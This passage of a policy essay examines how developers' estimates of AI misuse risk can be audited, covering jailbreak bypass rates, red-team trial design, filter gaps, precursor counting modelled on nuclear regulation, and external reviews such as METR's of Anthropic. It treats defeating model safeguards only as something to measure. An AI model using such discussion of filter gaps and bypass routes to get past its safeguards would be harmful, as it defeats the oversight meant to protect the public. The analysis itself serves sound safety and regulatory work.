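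These figures assume that a report leads to proof. Colleagues often disagree honestly about small probabilities, so one employee's higher estimate does not show that the company lied. A written estimate that managers accepted and then left out of the published report would be much stronger evidence.

Protection for whistleblowers may therefore encourage a company to keep no records of its internal estimates, much as GM told its staff to avoid the word "defect". A legal duty to record them would prevent this, and a safe harbour like Viscusi's would give the company less reason to resist the duty.

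## How can an outsider check or contest an estimate?

Suppose a developer claims a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone will use its model to cause a disaster next year. It expects 20 serious attempts, gives each a 5% chance of getting past the safeguards, and gives each attempt that gets past them a 0.1% chance of leading to disaster. Multiplying these three numbers gives the developer's estimate (20 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.001). An auditor with access to the company's records can test each number separately.

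### Auditing a claim of 1 in 1,000

The auditor can compare the 20 attempts with account data, which developers already collect. The radio station WDBO reports that between December 2025 and August 2026 Anthropic found people trying to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons. Say the developer in the example banned 18 accounts for serious attempts last year, and the auditor finds they belonged to 12 people. If monitoring catches 60% of such people, the total would be 20. But the detection rate is also an estimate, and if it could be anywhere from 30% to 90%, the total could be anywhere from 13 to 40.

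Checking the 5% bypass rate requires realistic trials. If testers make 60 attempts and none succeeds, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. This test is demanding because a developer whose true rate is exactly 5% has only a 5% chance of passing. To check 5% as a best estimate rather than an upper bound, the auditor would need more trials and should expect some bypasses. For example, ten bypasses in 200 trials would give a 95% interval of 2.4% to 9%.

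Each trial also has to resemble a real attempt, in which a skilled person might work for weeks and try any route to the model. At two weeks each, 60 trials take one person more than two years, and 200 take almost eight. A developer can send 10,000 automated requests overnight, but the results would be weak evidence of what a patient attacker could do. Ten testers using the same jailbreak don't count as ten separate trials.

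The auditor cannot test the last input because nobody has a record of what happens after 1,000 bypasses, so experts have to judge it. If their answers range from 0.01% to 1%, the claim ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100.

| Input | Developer's figure | Range after the audit | Yearly risk if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | 20 | 13 to 40 | 1 in 1,500 to 1 in 500 |
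| Chance of a bypass | 5% | 2.4% to 9% | 1 in 2,100 to 1 in 560 |
| Chance that a bypass leads to disaster | 0.1% | 0.01% to 1% | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 |

The audit is still useful. If it found 40 attempts and a 9% bypass rate, the estimate would rise to about 1 in 280, even if nobody disputed the last input. Investigators can also look for bypasses, which would average one a year according to the developer's figures. If those figures were right, there would be only a 2% chance of four or more in a year.

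### Finding the assumptions that matter

The table is a simple sensitivity analysis, which changes a model's inputs to see how far the result moves. If the three ranges are independent and roughly lognormal, the combined estimate has a range of about 140-fold. Knowing the number of attempts and the bypass rate exactly would narrow it only to 100-fold. More red-teaming would show whether the safeguards work but would barely narrow the combined range.

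Changing one input at a time can make a model look safer than it is. With all three inputs at their worst values, the risk is 1 in 28. Jackson and colleagues warn that where data are scarce, plausible changes to the inputs can significantly change a model's conclusions. Publishing only a central estimate hides this problem, so developers should also publish the ranges.

They also recommend keeping a register of the assumptions behind each input, with the evidence for each one and how confident the modellers are in it. For the example, it could look like this:

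| Assumption | Evidence | What would force a revision |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 people a year make a serious attempt | Banned accounts and samples of unflagged conversations | Ten or more attempts in a quarter |
| Filters cover every route to the model | A harmless test request through each route every day | Any test request that gets through |
| A bypass takes weeks of skilled work | Red-team records | Someone publishes a method that takes a day |
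| One bypass in 1,000 leads to disaster | Expert panel | A trial in which novices complete a step that used to defeat them |

The experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop generally wanted developers to revise their estimates when new evidence appears, such as a much more capable model or a new kind of attack, and not only on a fixed schedule. Choosing in advance which evidence requires a revision makes it harder for a developer to dismiss that evidence when it arrives.

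A register alone would not have exposed the gap in Anthropic's biological filters that The Next Web described. The company had not considered its feedback platforms a source of risk, so it might have left them off the list of routes. An auditor should therefore compare the register with the company's technical records of every system that can send requests to the model.

### Rival models

An outsider can also build a separate model of the same risk. If the disaster in the example is an epidemic, they might start with the 0.15% yearly baseline from the Centre for the Governance of AI's bioterrorism report. Suppose a third of attackers would use this developer's AI and it would double their chance of success. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused with the AI's help is then 0.15% × 1/3 × 2, or 1 in 1,000.

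If the rival's estimate matched the developer's, the agreement would be some evidence for the figure, because the rival used no account data or red-team results from the developer. It would be much weaker evidence if both had taken their most uncertain input from the same few experts. If the rival got a different figure, such as 1 in 50, the two sides could compare inputs to find out where they disagreed.

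Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop expected the field to need several models. Some wanted developers to build at least the basic model and outside evaluators to challenge or extend it with independent information. Even if two models give different estimates of total damage, both may indicate that one safeguard prevents more damage than another. That is enough to choose between the safeguards, but not to show whether the risk is below a legal limit.

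Rival modellers can also look for attacks that the developer left out. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that current risk analysis is weak mainly because it cannot list the possible catastrophes, and that inferring future risks only from past ones makes this worse. They propose generating and refining catastrophic scenarios systematically. If a developer had to give either a probability for each scenario or a reason for excluding it, outsiders could see which scenarios the developer's total estimate included.

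### Forecasts registered in advance

A developer can make its estimate easier to check by giving forecasts to an independent body before anyone knows the results. For example, it could forecast five serious attempts next quarter and a 22% chance of at least one bypass. Submitting forecasts in advance stops the developer from changing them afterwards or publishing only the accurate ones. If a forecast contains dangerous details, the developer can publish a cryptographic hash of it, a digital fingerprint that lets others check later that nobody altered the document.

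A forecast also needs a date and a person to grade it. The State of AI Report, an annual review, published a prediction about an AI cyberattack and scheduled the grading for its own October 2026 edition.

The Belfer Center's nine falsifiable predictions concern how the first major AI-enabled terrorist attack may happen. In an interview for *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026), Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the predictions, used thresholds from AI laws to define such an attack as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Investigators could therefore mostly agree on whether an event counted.

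Casper also predicted that the attacker would probably use either an open-weight model, which anyone can download, or a poorly safeguarded closed one. An attack using a well-safeguarded closed model would count against this prediction, but almost any safeguard will look poor after a successful attack. The forecaster could avoid this problem by defining "poorly safeguarded" beforehand, for example as having no working filter on the route the attacker used. The prediction still could not test an estimate of how often attacks will happen, because it is only about the kind of model an attacker will use.

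### How the nuclear regulator counts near misses

In 1979, in response to the review by Lewis and colleagues, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up the Accident Sequence Precursor programme to learn from near-accidents. Its staff search plants' event reports and inspection reports for anything that could have led to severe core damage if other equipment had also failed.

For each such event, they calculate a conditional probability of core damage. If a pipe broke, for example, they calculate how likely the remaining safety systems were to fail too. If a backup pump was out of order but was not needed, they calculate how much the chance of core damage rose during that time. The NRC calls an event a precursor if the result is at least 1 in 1,000,000, and a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

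Most reports describe less serious events. Plants filed 165 event reports in 2024, and the staff screened out 141 before analysing the other 24 (Hunter, 2025, *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*). The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* reports that the programme covered 63,005 events from 1969 to 2005 and found 262 precursors.

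| Conditional probability of core damage | Events, 1969–2005 |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 10 | 3 |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 21 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 140 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 71 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 25 |

These probabilities add up to an expected 0.36 to 3.6 damaged cores over the 37 years. The range is wide, but it draws on 262 events, whereas the country had only one core melt, at Three Mile Island. The three worst events account for about 84% of the total. One was the Browns Ferry fire, for which the programme's estimate is more than 30 times the reactor study's 1 in 300.

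The programme gave the regulator a safety target it could check every year. By 1999, the NRC was aiming for no more than one significant precursor a year (NRC 1999). There were 26 in the 37 years to 2005, or 0.7 a year. In a later summary, the NRC counted 138 precursors over a decade and noted that it had found the last significant one in 2002, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio.

The regulator does much of the analysis itself. According to *Transmittal of the Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2020 Annual Report* (Thaggard, 2021), five of the seven precursors in the 2020 report came from the programme's independent analyses. The NRC gives plant operators guidance on reviewing its analyses, and the public can search every precursor in the database on its *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page. But the conditional probabilities come from risk models, so the programme can underestimate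 an event's risk if its model leaves out a way the event could get worse.

### What to count for AI misuse

AI regulators could count similar events. The useful ones are common enough to count, close enough to a disaster to matter, and clear enough that two investigators would agree on whether they happened:

- A filter stops working on any route to a model for more than an hour.
- Someone finds a jailbreak that works on most of a fixed set of dangerous questions.
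- An unauthorised person gets access to a model without its safeguards, as a few contractors did with Mythos Preview.
- A user whom the company has banned for weapons work returns under another name and gets help.
- Police stop a plot in which the attacker had used a model to prepare.

A regulator could then rank these events as the NRC does. For example, with the worked audit's invented figures, there would be about 18 serious attempts during an eleven-month filter gap like Anthropic's. If 5% of the attackers used the unfiltered route, the gap would add about 0.87 bypasses. At a 0.1% chance of disaster per bypass, the added risk would be about 1 in 1,150, just below the NRC's threshold for a significant precursor.

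That figure is as uncertain as the 0.1%. But the regulator could say that an eleven-month gap was nearly 50 times as serious as a one-week gap on the same route, because the 0.1% appears in both calculations and cancels out.

Developers with better monitoring will report more precursors, so raw totals could make the more careful company look riskier. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring every developer to run the same daily tests. Pooling the results from all developers would also help. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) says that the nuclear programme mainly measures the risk from all plants together. A single AI developer would have even fewer events to count than the nuclear industry.

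### What external reviewers have achieved

Developers have begun to let outsiders examine their risk reports before the public sees all the evidence. The most detailed account is METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers a section of Anthropic's February 2026 report about automated research, not misuse. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, because Opus 4.6 could not easily replace even Anthropic's entry-level researchers.

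METR's reviewers began on March 6, when Anthropic gave them an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring the pace of its research, and the questions from a staff survey. They could ask Anthropic's staff questions in a shared chat channel. They sent a list of disagreements on March 25 and delivered the finished review on April 27.

Most of the disagreements were about the survey, which Anthropic had used as its main evidence. The survey asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Employees who thought the chance was 40% and employees who thought it was 0.1% would have given the same answer, so the survey could not support a rating of "very low".

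Five employees had first given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five, but not the people whose answers implied low risk. METR found no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, though METR saw only summaries of the conversations. Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, which METR learned only from its correspondence with the company.

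METR also objected to the argument itself, because AI could speed up research dangerously without replacing every researcher, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction. METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. It still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the lack of any credible report, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field of research.

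The review therefore changed the stated evidence more than the conclusion, and the rating stayed the same. METR dropped two criticisms from an updated version of the review because it expected Anthropic to correct its account of the survey. METR also recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an option such as "below 1%". A reader with only the public report could not have discovered the missing answer.

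Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, but it allowed publication without redactions. It also let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if it had never been published. In future, METR wants developers to be able to redact a review but not veto it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered risks from the internal use of AI at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its reviewers had more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier projects.

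### Reviews of misuse claims

METR did not review the sections of the February report on chemical and biological weapons, and said it lacked expertise in those fields and in cybersecurity. A later review by another group, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, used public evidence to examine Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the specialised expertise a well-resourced team would need for a novel chemical or biological weapon. The reviewers agreed that the model probably fell below this threshold but thought the evidence was thin.

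Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the main tests, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. In one automated test on designing RNA sequences, the model could use one million tokens, worth about $50. People had two or three hours, which the reviewers valued at $150 to $250 an hour. The reviewers estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. If so, the test may have understated what the model could do for an attacker with a larger budget.

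The reviewers found no sign that Anthropic had asked any outsider to check the chemical and biological claims, although it had given third parties an early version of the model to test for other risks. They wanted an assessor to see all the non-public data behind the decision and to get answers to follow-up questions. For a description of how this could work, they pointed to a report by the biosecurity group SecureBio on a recent Anthropic risk report.

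The Mythos 5.1 review was about a capability threshold, so even a perfect score from the reviewers would not have confirmed any probability of an attack. Anthropic's August 2026 report did contain a probability. According to Mowshowitz, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of its directors, could request an external review of that report but had not done so.

### Dangerous details and independent auditors

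To check a biological estimate, an auditor may need to know which step of making a pathogen the model helps with, but publishing that information would also help attackers. Jackson and colleagues recommend tiered disclosure, in which people's legal role and security clearance determine how much detail they see. In the worked audit, the public could see the three inputs, their ranges and the total. The auditor could also see account records and red-team transcripts, and a government laboratory could see the biological details.

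A company could abuse such a system by withholding embarrassing facts and calling them dangerous. One remedy is for an auditor to read the full version and say publicly whether the missing parts would change a reader's conclusion. When METR (2025) reviewed an earlier pilot risk report, for example, Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions, and METR commented on the company's choice of redactions.

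Some companies may not want to give a regulator their data. Jackson and colleagues' participants suggested a neutral body like NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which they said was created because companies hesitated to share data directly with regulators. The participants also wanted legal protection for developers that disclose a danger before they have fixed it.

An auditor with full access must also be willing to report what they find. The participants thought that no organisation should sell services to a developer and later audit it. How auditors are hired and paid also matters, as the pollution audits in Gujarat showed. Another problem in AI is that few people are qualified to do audits, and they often change jobs. For example, one person who helped write or advise on a November 2026 report on California's AI law for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, now works at Anthropic,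 and another works at OpenAI.

### Who can force a revision?

METR could persuade Anthropic to correct its report but could not force it to. Auditors generally have no power over an estimate unless a law or regulator gives their findings some effect. A simple rule would require the developer to answer each significant disagreement in writing and the regulator to decide any that remain.

An auditor's instructions matter as much as their powers. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* discusses reviews of whether a company follows its own safety framework. A company could pass such a review with a badly wrong estimate, as long as it produced the estimate the way it had promised. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* argues that auditors should also repeat the company's capability tests and attack its safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing*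 (2026) recommends that they examine the whole organisation, which would give them a better chance of finding a forgotten feedback platform. It proposes four levels of assurance, from an audit of one system over a limited time to continuous checks that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor.

Regulators can have much more effect. The European AI Office could in principle make a company redo an estimate. The AI Act also lets some outsiders start the process. Companies that build on a model can lodge a complaint about its provider, and a panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a formal alert.

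Courts are better suited to testing honesty. A judge can order a company to hand over internal estimates and make its staff testify under oath, which could reveal that managers believed the risk was 1 in 100 while publishing an estimate of 1 in 1,000. But a case usually starts after someone has been harmed, and not everyone can bring one. For example, only the state's attorney general can seek penalties under California's SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warns that without a strong requirement for third-party verification, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

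Members of the public can criticise what a company publishes, as the reviewers of Mythos 5.1 did, but the company doesn't have to reply. SB 53 gives critics some material. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* explains that large developers must summarise their risk assessments and disclose how far they involved third-party evaluators.

The Carnegie report *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, describes SB 53 as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies get the power to check it. The report calls the law a critical first step and says California must build its capacity for evaluation and assessment. It also recommends that the state make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and that it prepare for AI that fully automates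 AI research.

More evaluators would make audits like the worked example possible, but the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cautions that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. For instance, a company might present a certificate of compliance as proof that its risk estimate was right.

Better incident reporting would provide a record of precursors. SB 53 mostly defines a critical safety incident by harm that has already happened, so a filter gap that nobody exploited would probably not count. In the nuclear programme, a broken backup pump can count as a precursor even if nobody needed it. California would have to require reports of equivalent failures in AI safeguards before anyone could compile a similar record.

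## Should regulators ask for a number at all?

Even after an audit, any estimate of the probability of misuse rests partly on expert judgement. Regulators therefore have to decide whether such a number is more useful than a word like "low", or than no estimate at all.

### How readers interpret words

In March 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia within the year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped run the office, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a senior State Department official asked him a few days later what odds the phrase meant. Kent had about 65% in mind. *How likely is "likely"?* (Collins, 2018) quotes an account in which members of the board that dealt with such estimates gave Kent figures from 20% to 80%. Kent later argued that analysts should use a few standard expressions, always in the same way.

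Standard expressions help less than Kent hoped. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines its terms numerically; "virtually certain", for example, means a probability above 99%. Budescu, Por and colleagues tested such terms in 24 countries and 17 languages for *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, only 27% of the 10,000 participants read the terms as the panel intended, rising to 40% when people also saw the numbers.

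Participants tended to interpret high probabilities as lower than the panel meant, and low ones as higher. If people read AI risk reports the same way, a developer whose risk is tiny would gain by replacing "very low" with a number, while one with a larger risk would do better to keep the words.

Developers who report a number should also explain where it came from. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, points out that the IPCC calculates its likelihoods with two kinds of statistics that define probability differently. An AI developer's "1%" could likewise come from counting red-team successes or from averaging the opinions of nine experts, and a reader should trust the two to different degrees.

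### What numbers add

Murray and colleagues argue that a prediction of "significantly" more harm is hard to prove wrong, so modellers learn little from it. Numbers also show where people disagree, as they did with the two estimates of the chance of a network takeover.

Numbers also let regulators compare different risks. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, note that companies may set their capability thresholds for different dangers at very different levels of risk without realising it. If a company expressed its cyber and biological risks in the same unit, such as expected deaths, a regulator could see whether the company was accepting a hundred times more of one than of the other. The figures have to be absolute because, as Koessler and colleagues point out, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark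 attacks.

Henry Papadatos, one of Murray's co-authors, commented on drafts of the European code. In AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), he calls the code's requirement to estimate probability and severity a major advance, even though the drafters let companies give their estimates in words rather than numbers. He wants future rules to set explicit limits on risk, as aviation rules do, but concedes that this is still difficult for AI.

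### Numbers without a foundation

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think some probabilities should not inform policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that people trust a claim about risk more when it includes a number, even a guessed one. A forecaster can justify a probability with a set of similar past events (a reference class), as car insurers do, or deduce it from a reliable model of how the world works. Astronomers combine the two to estimate the risk from large asteroids, using thousands of small impacts to work out how frequency falls with size.

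Estimates of the probability of human extinction caused by AI rely only on personal judgement, because there is no reference class or tested theory to base them on. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%, even though participants had spent months trying to persuade one another.

Track records cannot settle which forecaster to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast. One always reports that probability, while the other reports 1% whenever it is lower. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would outscore the second on the logarithmic score, and a trillion on the Brier score. They conclude that forecasters can greatly overstate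 rare risks without anyone noticing. AI developers have more reason to understate them, but that is hard to detect too. By the same method, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to expose someone who divided every probability below 1% by ten.

Narayanan and Kapoor's other objection is about legitimacy. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and they do not think an unexplained guess is one. People can also misunderstand each other even when they use numbers. Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%.

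That essay is about extinction, but Narayanan and Kapoor say in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that AI risk in general has no useful reference class or precise model. That claim is too sweeping for misuse. Cybercrime has a long record of cases, and people find jailbreaks often enough to test forecasts of them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones because forecasters can build up a relevant record.

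Their argument is much stronger for the step from a capable attacker to mass deaths. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, even the people who best predicted the laboratory trial disagreed more widely about the yearly outbreak risk than the AI experts did about extinction. A probability of biological catastrophe therefore combines inputs that a developer can measure with others that are close to guesses. Once the developer multiplies them, a reader can no longer tell how much of the result is guesswork.

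In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan prefer measures that would help however likely misuse is, such as using AI to look for weaknesses in hospital and power grid networks, and screening orders for synthetic biology products. They accept that misuse is a real risk, but want a stronger justification for restricting what companies release.

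This is a good way to avoid some disputes about probability, but not all of them. A government with a limited budget still has to choose between screening orders and protecting hospitals. Anyone who decides to leave a model unrestricted is also assuming something about how dangerous it is.

### Gaming and what goes uncounted

A limit fixed in advance prevents a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that it also gives the company more reason to produce a low estimate. One of their remedies is for separate assessors to each estimate one stage of an attack, so that none of them can easily influence the total. However, assessors who work separately may have different attackers in mind.

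Numbers can also draw attention away from harms that are hard to count. The European code requires companies to assess harmful manipulation as well as cyberattacks. A company can express damage from ransomware in dollars, but the harm from a manipulated election has no obvious unit. If a regulator compared only the numbers, the company would have a reason to spend its safety budget on ransomware. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) favours quantification but warns of this "quantitative bias", the habit of giving figures too much weight because they look precise.

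### Positions in between

Koessler and colleagues would use risk estimates mainly to decide where to set capability thresholds. Suppose a regulator accepts an added risk of 1 in 1,000 a year. Under a risk model, the added risk is 1 in 10,000 if AI can guide novices through two of five laboratory steps, 1 in 2,000 for three steps and 1 in 300 for four. The threshold would then be four steps, where the added risk first exceeds the accepted level, and the developer would only have to test whether its AI model reaches that threshold.

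This approach separates the estimate from any particular release, which should make developers less tempted to adjust it. But if the risk model's estimates are ten times too low, an AI model that helps with three steps carries a risk of 1 in 200 and still passes. Koessler and colleagues therefore want estimates to inform thresholds and release decisions but not determine them, unless the estimates become more reliable.

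Touzet and colleagues would combine probabilities with fixed requirements, as all five industries they studied do. For example, an airliner must be able to climb after an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely that failure is. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which certifies that submarines can stay watertight and recover from flooding, does not accept probabilities as evidence because nobody can verify them. Engineers must instead supply observations, measurements or tests that others can check. Even so, submarine engineers have used probabilities to assess new technology for which they lack that kind of evidence, such as lithium-ion batteries, and AI is closer to that case.

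For the most severe AI risks, Touzet and colleagues want proof that the harm cannot happen, but they concede that nobody can yet provide it for today's AI models. For misuse, regulators could already set a more modest fixed requirement, such as a working filter on every way of accessing a model.

Another option is a safety case, the kind of structured argument that Clymer and colleagues built around red-team results. It can include evidence that doesn't fit into a probability, such as who is responsible for turning off a model. But a safety case still depends on how confident people are in each part. If an argument needs ten independent claims to be true and each has a 95% chance, the argument has about a 60% chance of holding. To reach 99.9%, each claim would need to be about 99.99% certain. Touzet and colleagues therefore want safety cases to use risk estimates as evidence rather than replace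 them.

Developers could also report ranges. Budescu (2016) advised the climate panel to put a range beside each term and narrow it where the data allow, as in "Likely (65%–75%)". For AI, Murray and colleagues describe Wisakanto and colleagues' proposal to use likelihood bands spanning orders of magnitude. A developer might report "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000", which is more honest about the uncertainty than "1 in 3,000". Bands also give developers less to gain from small adjustments to an estimate, except near a boundary, where changing it from 1.1 to 0.9 in 1,000 would move it into a lower band.

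### Ranking safeguards

How accurate an estimate needs to be depends on its use. Jackson and colleagues say that rough or directional estimates may be enough to prioritize safeguards, but enforcing a limit on risk may require cautious upper bounds.

Suppose better filters would prevent 60% of bypasses and stricter vetting of customers would prevent 20%, at the same cost. The filters would remove three times as much of the yearly risk as the vetting, whether that risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection has little force here, because the chance that a bypass leads to disaster affects both options equally. A regulator needs only the ratio between the two effects, and red-teaming can provide evidence about that. If both safeguards were simply rated "moderate", the regulator could not rank them.

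The accuracy of risk estimates matters more when the safeguards being compared address different dangers. The choice between a biological filter and a cyber filter depends on the relative size of the two risks, and a tenfold error in either estimate could reverse their ranking. Capability thresholds and fixed requirements help little with this choice because they show only whether a model or a safeguard passes.

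### Triggering extra scrutiny

Regulators need a rough idea of the absolute risk to decide whether to require extra scrutiny, but mistakes cost fairly little. Suppose an outside review costs $2 million and would cut the chance of a $20 billion disaster by a fifth. The review is worth its cost if that chance is above 1 in 2,000, because at 1 in 2,000 the expected loss is $10 million, and the review prevents a fifth of it.

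A review wastes $1.8 million on average if the true chance is 1 in 20,000, but skipping it loses $18 million on average if the true chance is 1 in 200. A regulator should therefore order the review when the top of the estimated range is above 1 in 2,000, even if the best estimate is below it. An estimate that is right to within a factor of ten is good enough for this decision, and so is a probability band.

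Capability thresholds can trigger reviews too, usually with less uncertainty, because developers can test what a model does. But unlike a capability threshold, a risk estimate would reflect a fivefold rise in the number of people trying to misuse a model whose abilities had not changed. Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing a risk limit could require a company to tell its board or the regulator, or to run more tests. If the company reported its risk only in words, it could avoid these requirements by choosing a milder word.

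### Approving a release

Using an estimate to approve a release requires much more accuracy, because the regulator has to know that the risk is below a fixed limit. Suppose the limit is 1 in 1,000 a year and the developer's best estimate is 1 in 2,000. The table assumes that the estimate is unbiased and its uncertainty is lognormal.

| True risk is 90% likely to be within | Chance that it exceeds the limit | Best estimate needed for 95% confidence |
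|---|---|---|
| A factor of 2 of the estimate | 5% | 1 in 2,000 |
| A factor of 3 | 15% | 1 in 3,000 |
| A factor of 10 | 31% | 1 in 10,000 |
| A factor of 100 | 40% | 1 in 100,000 |

An estimate good enough to trigger a review would leave almost a one-in-three chance of approving a model that was too dangerous. The developer could allow for this by aiming for 1 in 10,000. But the regulator would then need to know that the uncertainty was a factor of ten rather than 100, and nobody has enough outcomes to check that.

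Regulators would also have to agree on a limit. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

Under every alternative, someone still has to judge whether the risk is acceptable. A capability threshold is easier to test, but if it is set in the wrong place, a model below it can still pose an unacceptable risk. Checking a fixed requirement can confirm that the filters are on, but not that they are enough. A safety case brings this evidence together, but the regulator still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Policies that strengthen society's defences reduce the damage from a bad decision, but they don't remove the need to decide.

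A risk estimate is more useful for refusing a release than for approving one. Most estimates leave out some scenarios, and developers have reasons to understate the risk from the rest. If a developer's own estimate is still above the limit, the regulator has good grounds to stop the release, unless the inputs were deliberately cautious. An estimate below the limit is much weaker evidence that the model is safe, so the regulator should also require the model to pass capability tests and checks on its safeguards. But if an estimate can only count against a release, the developer has even more reason to keep it low, so the regulator would need an estimate from someone with no stake in the outcome.
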